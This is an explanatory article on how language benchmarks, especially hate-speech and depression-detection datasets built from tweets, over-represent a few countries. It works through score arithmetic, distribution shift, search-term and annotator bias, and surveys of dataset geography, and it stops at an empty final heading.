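# Geographic and cultural coverage of language benchmarks, and the risk of testing on one region's data

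## What a language benchmark is and how text differs between regions

A language benchmark is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers, which researchers use to score and compare systems that process text. For many tasks, the items come from only one or two countries, often from residents' social-media posts, but people treat the scores as if they applied everywhere.

Hate-speech detection, the automatic flagging of posts that attack people for their race, religion, sex or similar traits, is a clear example. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro et al., 2024) used a collection of American posts to train XLM-T, a language model already trained on tweets in many languages, to detect hate speech. The model scored 84.2 out of 100 on posts held back from that collection for testing, but 0.6 on a random sample of about 30,000 Nigerian tweets, even though most Nigerian tweets are in English.

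The fall from 84.2 to 0.6 has several causes, and only some of them have to do with Nigeria.

### What the scores measure

A detector of this sort learns from a training set, in which each post has a label chosen by a person, called the annotator. In the Nigerian study the labels were hateful, offensive (insulting, but without a target group) and neutral. The developers then score the detector on a test set, whose labels it has not seen. Both sets usually come from one collection, which the developers shuffle and split, for example using nine-tenths for training and the rest for testing. Any peculiarity of the collection, such as its country or platform, then appears equally in both sets, so the test cannot expose it. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models on unfamiliar data, notes that good results on such a split have often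 been a poor guide to harder kinds of generalisation.

To see how the scores are calculated, suppose a detector ranks 100 posts from most to least suspicious, and the four hateful posts land in places 1, 2, 5 and 10. If the detector flags the top five, three of its flags are right. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, is 3/5, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of hateful posts that it flags, is 3/4, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. Plain accuracy would be close to useless here, because the detector classifies 97 of the 100 posts correctly, and a program that flagged nothing would classify 96 correctly.

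Precision, recall and F1 all depend on the decision to stop at five. Average precision needs no cut-off. It is the mean of the precision at each rank where a hateful post appears (1/1, 2/2, 3/5 and 4/10), which is 0.75. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes it equivalently as the area under the precision-recall curve. Some papers write this score as 0.75 and others as 75. The 84.2 and 0.6 above are average precision on the scale from 0 to 100.

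All of these except recall move with prevalence, the share of all posts that are hateful. Call the prevalence π, the recall r, and the share of harmless posts that the detector flags by mistake f. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The detector in the example has r = 0.75 and f = 2/96, about 2%. In English hate-speech datasets, about 31% of posts are hateful because their makers seek out hateful posts. At that prevalence, the detector's precision would be 94%. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.16% of random Nigerian tweets were hateful, and at that prevalence the same detector, with the same error rates, would have a precision of 5%. Average precision also falls with prevalence. A program that ranked posts at random would score roughly the prevalence, which is about 0.16 out of 100 for the Nigerian sample, so a score of 0.6 is not far above random.

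The same study allows a rough estimate of how much of the fall is arithmetic of this kind, because the team also trained XLM-T on Nigerian posts. That version scored 79.0 on held-out posts from its own collection and 22.5 on the random tweets, a drop of more than fifty points even though both sets of posts were Nigerian. The American-trained version scored 0.6 on the same random tweets. Prevalence cannot explain the gap between 22.5 and 0.6, because both detectors were tested on identical posts, so the gap must come from their training data. The random sample contains only 49 hateful tweets, but the margin of error on the 22.5 is 3.7 points either way, far too small to close the gap.

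The same arithmetic applies to newer models. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) assembled 540,000 labelled tweets from one day in 2022 and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on random samples from that day. It reached high recall only at very low precision. Among the conventional detectors they tested, the best average precision was 0.05 on Nigerian tweets and 0.07 on American ones. A very low score on random posts therefore doesn't prove a regional problem. Finding one requires a comparison like the one with the two versions of XLM-T.

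### Language, dialect, country and culture

The American and Nigerian posts are both mostly in English, so the difficulty of using an American detector on the Nigerian posts is not simply a language problem. A language is a system such as English or Hausa. A dialect is a variety of a language that belongs to a place or social group and has its own words and grammar. A country is a territory under one government, and a culture is, roughly, what a group of people take for granted when they read each other. Researchers use language, dialect and country as stand-ins for culture because they cannot identify culture directly from a tweet, but none of the three matches it exactly.

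Language is a good proxy for culture with Basque or Yoruba, whose speakers largely share a culture, but a poor one with English, which people speak in more than 50 countries. Dialect is finer-grained and sometimes indispensable, since Moroccan and Syrian Arabic, for example, are not mutually intelligible. But one country can have several dialects, as the United States does with African-American English, and people who speak the same dialect can still disagree about what is insulting. Country can be too broad a category. Tonneau and colleagues recruited one annotator from each of the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani for their Nigerian dataset, but much of the hate speech they were looking for is between these groups, so there is no single Nigerian reading of it.

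A common compromise is the geo-cultural context, which pairs one language with one country, for example English in Nigeria. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it in *From Languages to Geographies* to study where hate-speech data come from, and they acknowledged its limits. Emigrant communities mix two cultures, and many people in India and Nigeria mix languages within a post, which a pairing with one language does not capture. Users also give false locations or none. In the 2026 study, the team could assign a country to only about a quarter of users. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) used nationality to measure culture in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* and called it a starting point.

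### Five ways in which text differs

Texts from different regions differ most visibly in topic. HateDay consists of 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four mainly English-tweeting countries, all from one day in September 2022. Religious hate made up 41% of the hate in the Indian sample, most of it against Muslims, while the Kenyan sample had none. In German tweets, 66% of the hate was political. Caste-based hate appeared only in the Indian sample. Nigerians often direct hate at the Fulani, an ethnic group whose herdsmen are a frequent target, and that name will rarely appear in the training data of a detector trained on American posts.

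Readers can misjudge a text on a familiar topic if they don't recognise a name or institution in it. Lee and colleagues collected 1,580 English posts and had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label each one as hate or not hate. One post is a joke about trees in Harlem, which readers can recognise as racist only if they know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York. The South African label was "not hate" and the other four were "hate", perhaps because the South African annotators didn't know about Harlem. Another post calls the EFF a terrorist organisation, and an annotator has to know that the EFF is a South African political party to judge it.

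Regions also differ in dialect and in how people mix languages. About 77% of the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues gathered from Nigerian users were in English, 7% were in Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, and the rest included Hausa, Yoruba and posts that mix English with Pidgin. "She don already made up her mind sha" is a neutral remark, but a hate speech detector trained on American text may have had nothing like it in its training data. Familiar spellings with unfamiliar meanings do more harm. The Hausa for "how are you" contains a word spelled like an American slur against Jews, and the American-trained XLM-T gave tweets with this greeting very high hate scores.

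Regions also differ in how common hate speech is. In Tonneau and colleagues' HateDay sample, 1.7% of Indian tweets were hateful, against 0.3% of Nigerian and 0.2% of Kenyan ones. With the same error rates in both countries, the detector from the worked example would have a precision of about 38% in India and 7% in Kenya. In practice its false alarm rate would vary too. Many false alarms come from posts that are offensive but not hateful, and these outnumbered hateful posts by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese.

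Finally, people in different regions label text by different standards. Tonneau and colleagues point out that "Paki" is a neutral abbreviation of "Pakistani" in Pakistan but a racial slur in Britain. The Britannica Dictionary's *Paki* entry marks the word as British and very offensive. Spanish has milder cases, such as "fregar", which can carry a misogynistic undertone in Spain but not in Ecuador. In the collection of Lee and colleagues, only 56.2% of posts received the same label in all five countries. Labels from Australia and Britain matched on 83.7% of posts, and those from Singapore and South Africa matched on 74.0%.

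Some of that is ordinary disagreement between individuals. To check, Lee and colleagues formed random groups of annotators from all five countries and compared their labels. Labels from different countries agreed less than labels from different random groups, by 2.58 standard deviations on average, so nationality matters. But after reading the disputed posts, the team attributed most of the disagreement to sarcasm and to annotators' personal views on divisive subjects. Words with two meanings, like "Paki", are the clearest examples of a difference in standards but probably not the most common.

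### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe a collection of labelled posts by a joint distribution p(x, y), where x is the post and y the right label. It can be written as p(x) p(y|x), which is how often each post occurs times how likely each label is to be right for that post. It can also be written as p(y) p(x|y), which is how common each label is times how often each post occurs among posts with that label. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out the three standard ways two collections can differ.

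In covariate shift, the inputs p(x) change but the right answer for any given post, p(y|x), stays the same. This happens with new topics, names and dialects. For example, an insult in Pidgin is still an insult, but the detector was not trained on any like it. In label shift, also called prior shift, the class shares p(y) change but the posts within each class stay similar, as when prevalence differs between regions. In concept shift, the posts are the same but the right answer p(y|x) changes, as with "Paki". *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a harmless example of concept shift, the way names for soft drinks vary across the United States. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses "label shift" for what most others call concept shift.

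Real regions seldom differ in only one of these ways, and a change in one can cause a change in another. For example, HateDay and the 2026 study used tweets from the same day but found different prevalences of hate because they labelled it by different standards. HateDay counted attacks on political groups as hate and found that 0.7% of tweets were hateful, on average across its languages and countries. The 2026 study counted only attacks on groups protected by Twitter's policy, which excludes political groups, and found 0.29% across the languages.

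Suppose a developer responds to the Nigerian result by collecting ten times as many American posts. This can partly correct for the difference in inputs. The larger sample will include a few posts by Nigerians in Houston, and the developer can use unlabelled Nigerian tweets to estimate how much more common such posts are in Nigeria and give them proportionally more weight in training. Reweighting can't help with sentences that never appear in American posts. The developer still won't know what share of Nigerian posts are hateful, but can put plausible figures into the precision formula and calculate in advance how much precision would fall.

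When the same text has a different right answer in another region, the text itself gives no warning. A million more British posts with British labels would make a detector more confident that "Paki" is a slur, and its score on a British test set would stay high. Unlabelled posts from Pakistan would not help either, because the word looks the same there. Only labels from people who read the word as Pakistanis do would show the error. Even then, it is unclear what the detector should do. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* observes that when training and test data give contradictory labels to the same input, nobody can say which decision is good generalisation. One remedy is to add information such as the author's country to the input, so that the same sentence can have different right answers in Lahore and Leeds. This would still fail for a Pakistani student in Leeds writing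 to friends at home if the input gave the country as Britain.

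## How a social-media benchmark comes to represent one country

Few social-media benchmarks record which country each post came from, so a developer who wants Pakistani readers to label Pakistani posts often cannot identify those posts. To build a benchmark, developers choose a platform, keep posts in one language, search them for relevant keywords, recruit people to label the results and remove personal details before publication. Each step can change which countries the benchmark represents, and for English this often happens without anyone choosing a country.

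### Platform and language

Tonneau and colleagues examined hate-speech datasets in eight languages and found that Twitter, now called X, was by far the most common source. A benchmark built from tweets reflects who uses Twitter, and most English tweets come from the United States. Among the users in English hate-speech datasets whose country the team could identify, the distribution across countries closely matched that of all English-language Twitter users, with a correlation of 0.99.

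The next step, filtering by language, can exclude more people from some countries than from others when the filter applies to users. A filter on individual posts keeps English posts from Lagos as readily as those from Chicago. In *CLPsych 2015 Shared Task*, Coppersmith, Dredze and colleagues (2015) built a dataset for detecting depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from tweets, keeping only users whose tweets were at least 75% English according to an automatic detector. Someone in Manila who writes 60% in English and 40% in Tagalog would fail that test, while hardly anyone in Ohio would. In *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gathered mainly English-tweeting users in seven countries and found posts that mixed languages among Nigerian, Indian and Philippine users, but none among American, British and Australian ones.

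### Search words

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites a range of estimates in which at most 3% of random tweets are abusive. Even at 3%, a team that wanted 4,640 abusive tweets would have to label about 155,000. Benchmark makers therefore search for words that tend to appear near abuse, and those words depend on what people argue about, which differs between countries.

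The Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) contains 14,100 tweets, of which 4,640 are offensive. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, began with nine search terms and had six experts label 300 of the resulting tweets. They dropped "medical marijuana", "they are" and messages to *The New Yorker*, which yielded few offensive tweets. They then added "MAGA" (Donald Trump's slogan, "Make America Great Again"), "antifa", "conservatives" and "liberals", because they considered political tweets more likely to be offensive. These four terms, together with "gun control" and messages to Breitbart News, a far-right American site, supplied half of the dataset. The team sampled evenly within each half, so each of the six political terms supplied about a twelfth of the dataset, or nearly 1,200 tweets.

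On average, 30% of the tweets found with political terms were offensive, only slightly more than the 27% for the plain phrases "you are", "she is" and "he is". The best search used no phrase and selected tweets that Twitter's own filter had marked as unsafe, of which 59% were offensive. The non-political half of OLID was about 35% offensive, already above the team's target of around 30%. Without the American politics, the dataset might have contained fewer insults aimed at groups, but it would still have had enough offensive tweets.

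These terms are better evidence of a tweet's subject than of its author's country. "Conservatives" and "liberals" are also party names in Canada, for example. In November 2025 X began showing accounts' locations, and Axios (2025) reported that several accounts of supposed Trump-supporting women, with "#MAGA" in their profiles, were in Thailand. NewsGuard, a firm that tracks online misinformation, found purportedly American political accounts in Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa, according to Fortune (2025). X warns that recent travel can affect the displayed country. It is reasonable to say that half of OLID is largely about American politics. Most authors in that half were probably American, but nobody can give the percentage.

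OLID became a standard test. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) reported that about 800 teams signed up for a 2019 competition that used it, and 115 submitted results. *Measuring Geographic Performance Disparities of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Lwowski, Rad and Rios, 2022) reused its phrases to gather new tweets from American cities. *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025) used OLID partly because major competitions had used it.

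A dataset's search terms can also tie it to one country by accident. For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) labelled 16,914 English tweets as racist, sexist or neither. One of their 17 search terms was "MKR", from the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian television cooking contest whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. The hashtag was the third most frequent term in the sexist tweets, and "kat", apparently a contestant's name, was the fifth. When Waseem and Hovy trained a simple detector on the tweets, the letter sequences "ka" and "kat" were among the first five in their list of the strongest signs of sexism.

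The dataset as a whole is not Australian, because most of the other search terms, such as "gamergate" and "notallmen", belonged to arguments that ran across the English-speaking internet. Wiegand and colleagues found that one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two others wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones, so most of the abuse came from wherever those three users lived.

Search terms also influence what a detector learns. In the same dataset, words such as "football" and "commentator" appeared almost only in abusive tweets, because many of the sexist tweets were about women as football commentators. Wiegand and colleagues ran a detector trained on this dataset over 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, though at most 5% were. Deleting the 17 search terms from the dataset lowered the detector's F1 on held-out tweets from 80.5 to 76.3,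 so part of its original score came from recognising those terms.

### Finding people by diagnosis

Researchers building depression datasets usually look for users who announce a diagnosis. Coppersmith's team searched for statements such as "I was just diagnosed with" depression or PTSD, and a human annotator removed jokes and quotations. This left 477 users with depression and 396 with PTSD across the training and test sets, with up to 3,000 recent tweets from each. *Depression Detection via Harvesting Social Media* (Shen, Jia and colleagues, 2017) used a stricter English pattern, requiring "I'm", "I was", "I am" or "I've been" before "diagnosed depression".

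A person enters either dataset only after seeing a doctor, receiving a diagnosis and disclosing it publicly in the expected English words. Shen and colleagues note that more than 70% of patients would not consult a doctor in the early stages of depression. Access to doctors and the risks of disclosure differ between countries. Ali and colleagues point out that people who disclose mental illness can face shame or lose opportunities in some places, and that people in different countries may use different phrases for the same distress. The search therefore favours countries where diagnosis is common and disclosure is fairly safe, but the size of this bias is unknown because neither dataset gives its users' countries.

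For each user who announced a diagnosis, Coppersmith's team chose a random comparison user of the same estimated gender and the closest estimated age, but did not match on country. If the users with a diagnosis were more often American than the comparison users, a detector could raise its score by recognising Americans. Shen's team introduced a similar difference in time, taking depressed users from tweets posted between 2009 and 2016 and comparison users from December 2016 alone.

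### Annotators

A post and its annotator often come from different countries. For *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (2018), workers on a paid crowdsourcing site labelled 80,000 English tweets, with five judgements per tweet. Of the workers, 48% came from Venezuela, 9.8% from the United States, 6.3% from Egypt and 4% from India. Zampieri's team hired workers through Figure Eight, a similar site, but did not state their countries. The team also discarded work from people who failed test questions that the six experts had labelled beforehand. This removes careless workers, but also careful ones who read the test tweets differently from the experts, so it could hide differences in national standards.

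Waseem and Hovy, both at the University of Copenhagen, labelled the tweets themselves and asked an outside annotator, a 25-year-old student of gender studies, to review the labels. One tweet called something "just horrible" and carried the hashtags "#lemontarts" and "#MKR". Waseem and Hovy had labelled it sexist, but the reviewer disagreed. Someone who had watched the episode could better judge whether the tweet insulted the contestants or the dessert.

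### The missing record of location

Researchers struggle to check afterwards which countries a benchmark's posts came from, because only 1–2% of tweets carry geographic coordinates and profile locations can be false. To avoid guessing, Ali and colleagues used only people with geotagged tweets and assigned each to the country where they had posted most. They reviewed 1,556 of 16,112 possible cases by hand and confirmed 267 real disclosures of depression. The review included every candidate from India and Nigeria, and it confirmed 19 people from India and 15 from Nigeria. Requiring a reliable location removes most of the sample and limits the rest to people who share their whereabouts.

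Privacy explains some of the gap. Zampieri's team kept no user information or tweet identifiers, so nobody can now look up who wrote the tweets in OLID. Coppersmith's team removed locations under rules approved by a university ethics board but left in each user's time zone, which separates London from New York but not New York from Toronto. Neither precaution prevented the teams from publishing totals by country. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020), a review of 63 training datasets, found that only four fully described the people who wrote the posts.

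Where a dataset's makers work does not reliably show which country its posts come from. A team in Denmark produced the dataset that drew on an Australian cooking contest, and OLID's six authors worked in Britain, the United States, Qatar and India.

### What a score from one country can claim

Suppose a detector classifies 90% of test posts correctly in a country that has 30% of its intended users, and nobody has tested it anywhere else. Let x be its accuracy for the other 70%. If all users post equally often, accuracy over everyone is

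0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × x = 0.27 + 0.7x

The test doesn't measure x, which could in principle be anything from 0 to 1, so overall accuracy lies between 27% and 97%. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the untested users.

| Assumption about the other 70% of users | Accuracy over all users |
|---|---|
| None | 27% to 97% |
| At least 50%, as good as a coin toss between two labels | 62% to 97% |
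| No better than in the tested country, and at most ten points worse | 83% to 90% |
| The same as in the tested country | 90% |

All four rows use the same test data. A developer who reports "83% to 90%" got the 90% from a test, but the 83% also depends on an assumed ten-point gap, perhaps based on experience with similar systems. Anyone who doubts that gap has no reason to accept the 83%. Using 90% as the upper limit is also an assumption, since posts elsewhere could be easier to classify. People commonly report 90% for all users, which relies on the strongest assumption in the table without stating it.

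More data from the same country would not help much. A million extra test posts would measure the 90% more precisely, but the first range would stay 70 points wide because 70% of users would still be untested. Testing in a second country narrows the range. If that country has 20% of users and the detector scores 80% there, the range becomes 43% to 93%. A developer who needs 80% overall can also solve the formula for x. With only the first country tested, the detector must score at least 76% on the remaining users, and people who know those regions can debate whether that is realistic.

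The calculation assumes that the 90% is right for the tested country, which requires test posts that resemble what people there write. OLID's tweets don't resemble American tweets in general, because half of them came from searches for "gun control" and five other political terms. The calculation also needs the share of a detector's users that the benchmark covers, which can't be determined for OLID because it doesn't record countries.

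### The case for one-country data

Data from one country can be enough when a detector is meant only for that country: a detector for Jordan needs only a fair Jordanian test. Makers of Arabic and Spanish datasets have often focused on one country deliberately. Tonneau and colleagues found that the largest Arabic hate-speech dataset sampled users located in Jordan, and that the makers of a Spanish one searched for Chilean words. They recommend that others also focus on one place and name it. A detector built for Chile from such data may be more useful there than one built from a little data from each of twenty countries.

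A uniform source also makes differences easier to explain. If a benchmark took its British posts from Twitter and its Nigerian posts from Facebook, a gap between them could come from the country or the platform. Wiegand and colleagues chose two Twitter datasets for one of their comparisons for this reason. Lwowski and colleagues took all their tweets from the United States in early 2020, using a collection about Covid-19, and varied only the city. Staying in one country let them check their 14,090 tweets against the census. Cities with a larger share of Black residents had more tweets in African-American English, with a correlation of 0.57, which suggests that the sample reflected the places it came from.

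Across five kinds of detector trained on OLID, the average F1 ranged from 0.59 in Houston to 0.72 in Detroit, so even a claim about the United States as a whole leaves out a good deal of variation. In cities near the Mexican border, for example, the detectors often missed racist tweets that called migrants a "horde".

Another defence is that a benchmark exists to compare systems, but the better system on one population may not be better on another. Coppersmith and colleagues tested systems on equal numbers of depressed and comparison users. They estimated that false alarms would be 7 to 15 times as frequent in the general population, but argued that this would affect all systems equally and leave the ranking fair. A change in the proportion of depressed users doesn't alter how two systems with the same false-alarm rate rank on precision, but it can alter how systems rank on average precision,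 the study's main measure.

Suppose two systems rank users by how likely they are to be depressed. System A ranks half of the depressed users above everybody else, and the other half below half of the comparison users. System B ranks all the depressed users together, below only 5% of the comparison users. If the two groups are the same size, B has the higher average precision, at about 0.85 to A's 0.80. If there are ten comparison users for every depressed one, A's is higher, at about 0.57 to B's 0.45. Benchmarks from two countries with different rates of depression could therefore rank the same systems differently, even if people in both countries wrote the same way.

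A benchmark's broad ranking of models may hold up better from place to place than its scores. In the test by Lwowski and colleagues, the same kind of detector, a convolutional neural network, had the highest F1 in all 15 cities, but its F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.75. When they ranked every version of every detector, including versions that differed only in their initial word representations, the order changed substantially between cities. A benchmark from one place may be enough for choosing between very different designs, but it is a weaker guide to the small differences between neighbouring entries on a leaderboard.

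## Surveys of which countries benchmark data represent

Few benchmarks record where their text came from, so researchers have looked up the people and places named in a text, located the people who wrote posts, and used language models to search the papers that introduced datasets for evidence of a country. These methods measure different things, so they can give different results for the same text. If a journalist in Nairobi writes in Swahili about a French election, the names in the story point to France, the journalist's location points to Kenya, and a paper that describes the story only as "Swahili news" doesn't identify a country.

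### Names in the text

Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos (2021), in *Dataset Geography*, assumed that people mostly write about things near them, so that the names in a text hint at which part of the world it represents. Their program finds the names in a dataset, matches each to an entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and looks up the countries in that entry. For a person, it takes the countries of birth, death and citizenship. For a place, it takes the country the place is in, and for an organisation, the country of its location or headquarters. Copernicus was born in Toruń and died in Frombork, both in modern Poland. Wikidata also lists him as a citizen of the Kingdom of Poland, but the program ignores states that no longer exist, so he counts for Poland alone. Einstein was born in Ulm and died in Princeton, so he counts for both Germany and the United States.

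The team then compared these countries with the places where the language's speakers live. For Swahili, it chose Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda. One dataset it tested was MasakhaNER, news text in ten African languages in which annotators had marked the names. In the Swahili part, only about 17% of the names were linked to those five countries, or to the five and their neighbours (the paper describes the figure both ways). Names from the United States, France and China were common, and 156 countries and territories had none.

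The 17% measures what the text is about and is weak evidence of who wrote it or who reads it, so it doesn't make MasakhaNER a poor sample of African text. The same method linked more than 80% of the names in the Dholuo part to Kenya, and the names in the Yoruba and Igbo parts centred on Nigeria. Swahili news may carry more foreign stories, which Tanzanians read too.

The method is more informative when used to compare datasets built for the same purpose. Faisal and colleagues applied it to the English questions in four question-answering benchmarks.

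| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Names from English-speaking countries | Countries with no names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google searches | 80% | 49 |
| SQuAD | Annotators | 63% | 93 |
| TyDi-QA | Annotators | 57% | 113 |
| MLQA | Annotators | 53% | 80 |

India ranked third among English-speaking countries in Natural Questions but seventh in SQuAD. The three annotator-written benchmarks contained almost no names from Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa. Faisal and colleagues concluded that real searches give a better estimate of how useful a system would be to English speakers around the world. Natural Questions is also large, and a larger dataset will leave fewer countries at zero whatever its source, so the last column partly reflects dataset size.

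The team also tested which features of a country best predict how many names it has in these benchmarks. On its own, total national income (GDP) explained 51% to 56% of the variation between countries, population explained 27% to 40%, and income per person explained 13% to 18%. The question sets therefore favour countries with large economies, which are not always the countries with high income per person.

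Adding population to a model that already contained income and distance from the language's home countries did not improve its predictions, and the team took this as further evidence that the datasets don't reflect population. This evidence is weak because total income is population multiplied by income per person, so it already carries much of the same information. The direct comparison, in which income explains far more than population does, is better evidence. The team concedes that Western culture and politics affect people everywhere, so some of the Western names may reflect what people in Lagos or Manila want to ask about.

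Other errors come from the tools. Wikidata probably covers Western people and places better, so a Tanzanian councillor is less likely to have an entry than an American one. The method may therefore underestimate how local a Swahili text is. It also works only at the level of countries. A Basque dataset with many names from Madrid and Paris would look representative, because Basque speakers live in Spain and France.

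Researchers can use the mapping to split a model's score by region. Faisal and colleagues compared two models on questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. The model trained on Telugu questions did about equally well on questions with Asian names and those with European names. The model trained on SQuAD and machine translations of it scored almost 20 points lower on questions with Asian names than on those with European names.

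Researchers have since counted the places mentioned in image captions. In *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), South America accounts for less than 2% of the images in collections with English captions and 26.4% of those with Spanish captions. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) uses a similar count and warns that it measures the places a caption mentions, not where the photograph or the contributor came from. For example, a picture of Machu Picchu posted by a tourist from Ohio counts toward Peru.

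### Authors' locations

Tonneau and colleagues surveyed hate-speech datasets in eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and located the people who wrote tweets in them. They found 143 candidate datasets and kept the 75 that were available, documented and specifically about hate speech. In 2016 all the datasets were in English, and by 2023 English made up 39%. The 39% appears to be a running total, since 29 of the 75 datasets are English, in which case the share among newer datasets must be lower. The team could not obtain half of the Indonesian datasets it found or 38% of the Portuguese ones, which may make English look more dominant than it is.

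A falling share of English does not mean that the English data come from more countries, so the team looked for each author's country in the English, Arabic and Spanish data. It used a tweet's coordinates where available, and otherwise the location the user typed into their profile, which Google's mapping service converts to a country. A hand check of 50 locations in each language found that 92% to 96% of these conversions were right.

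Most of the English authors were in the United States and Britain, most of the Arabic ones in Jordan, and most of the Spanish ones in Chile and Spain. Tonneau and colleagues calculated an over-representation ratio for each country by dividing its share of the located authors by its share of a reference population, such as everyone who speaks the language.

Suppose a country has 60% of the authors whose location is known but 20% of the language's speakers. Its ratio is 60/20, or 3, so the datasets include three times as many authors from that country as its share of speakers would predict. A second country with 4% of the authors and 20% of the speakers has a ratio of 0.2, or one-fifth as many authors as predicted, which the team's map shows as −5.

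The measured imbalance depends on the reference population. If the first country had 50% of the Twitter users who write in the language, its ratio against Twitter would be only 1.2, and most of the imbalance would come from the platform, not the dataset makers. The team used three references: all speakers, the audience that Facebook's advertising tool reports for Facebook and Instagram, and everyone who tweeted in the language on one day in September 2022. Compared with both speakers and the Facebook audience, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia were overrepresented among English authors, while India, Nigeria and Pakistan were underrepresented. Egypt, Algeria and Iraq were underrepresented among Arabic authors, as were Colombia, Venezuela and Peru among Spanish authors.

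The English datasets closely followed Twitter's mix of countries, but the correlation was only 0.43 for Spanish and 0.21 for Arabic. Even for English, the team found large gaps for individual countries. One very large country can push a correlation close to 1 while the shares of smaller countries are several times too high or too low.

The Arabic result depends heavily on one large dataset from Jordan, whose 403,688 tweets make up 84% of the Arabic posts in the survey. Without it, Jordan would probably not stand out. The other datasets include several from the Gulf and the Levant. The finding is correct for the Arabic data as a whole but doesn't describe a typical Arabic dataset.

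The English result has a different weakness, missing data. The surveyed English datasets contain about 623,000 posts. The team had identifiers for about 156,000 tweets, found some location information for 64,000 of them, and could assign a country to 50,116, or 8% of all the English posts. The team could assign a country to 27% of the Spanish posts and 52% of the Arabic posts.

A sample of 50,000 would be large enough if it were random, but users in some countries may be more willing than others to share their location. Suppose two countries each wrote half of 10,000 posts, and researchers can locate 12% of the posts from the first country and 4% from the second. Of the 800 posts they locate, 600 will come from the first country. It will seem to have written 75% of the dataset instead of 50%, and its over-representation ratio will be 1.5 times its true value. Nobody knows how large this effect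 is in the real data. It would have to be very large to reverse the finding about India, whose English speakers greatly outnumber Britain's, but it could easily change the size of the ratios.

The team also checked whether annotators came from the same place as the posts. About two-thirds of the Spanish datasets and 63% of the Arabic ones had documented origins for both, and these matched at least partly. None of the English datasets had both documented, and most listed only the platform, such as Twitter, and the website that supplied the annotators.

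### What the papers state

Most benchmark text doesn't record where its authors were, so a survey of the whole field has to rely on what the benchmark makers documented. For *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) searched the ACL Anthology, the Association for Computational Linguistics archive that holds the field's main conference papers. They used a small language model to pick out, from 119,963 entries, the papers whose abstracts proposed a dataset. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to extract the language, the task and any evidence of a country from the full papers.

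The team checked 400 of these results by hand and found many errors. For example, the model had assigned a collection of guessing-game dialogues to the United States because its makers worked at the University of Pittsburgh, although the paper described the players only as native English speakers. The team then tightened its rules so that neither an author's address nor a language spoken in many countries counts as evidence, and ran all the papers again with a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. This produced 13,462 records, each for a dataset that a paper introduced, compiled or substantially extended.

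Papers directly connected the data to a country for 2,447 of the records, or 18.2%. The team inferred a country for another 1,059 from indirect evidence, such as the label "Egyptian Arabic". It could not establish a country for the remaining 9,956, or 74.0%.

The records with direct evidence contain 4,421 country mentions, because one dataset can cover several countries. The United States, China, India, Britain and Germany account for 36.4% of these mentions. Of the 197 countries and territories on the team's list, 121 have ten or fewer mentions, and 39 have none. Language labels don't show much of this imbalance. China accounts for 89% of country mentions among Chinese datasets, but the United States, Britain and India together account for about half of the mentions among English datasets.

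The team also sorted the records into 30 kinds of task, such as translation, summarisation and question answering, and found that 79.2% of the 5,910 possible pairs of country and task had no dataset. Some of these gaps were unavoidable, because 4,421 mentions could not fill 5,910 pairs even if each went to a different one. If the mentions fell at random, about 47% of the pairs would be empty. The gap between 47% and 79% reflects concentration on certain countries and tasks. Even among countries with ten or more datasets, the median country covered 11 of the 30 tasks, and its three most common tasks made up 56% of its records. Belgium's 26 datasets covered only seven kinds of task.

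Nwatu and colleagues distinguished the represented country, whose people or content appear in a dataset, from the producing country, where its makers' institutions are. They could identify the producing country for 98% of records because papers list their authors' affiliations. The two countries often differ. AfriSpeech-Dialog, for example, represents Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, but its makers worked in the United States. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough data to judge, most of the datasets representing them were made entirely by institutions in other countries.

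| Represented country | Datasets with at least one maker in that country |
|---|---|
| China | 75% |
| United States | 60% |
| India | 54% |
| Nigeria | 22% |
| Russia | 14% |
| Egypt | 11% |

The table classifies researchers by where their institutions are, so a Nigerian researcher at an American university counts as American. A low figure therefore doesn't prove that outsiders wrote or labelled the data.

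Counting only the countries that produce datasets can give a more lopsided picture. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) audited datasets used to train AI systems and found that North American and European datasets supplied 93% of the text. The Gini coefficient for the makers' countries was 0.92, where 0 means all countries contribute equally and a value close to 1 means a single country contributes everything. But some of the text from European institutions may well come from Africa or Asia, as the Nigerian and Egyptian figures above suggest.

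### Languages, regions and tasks

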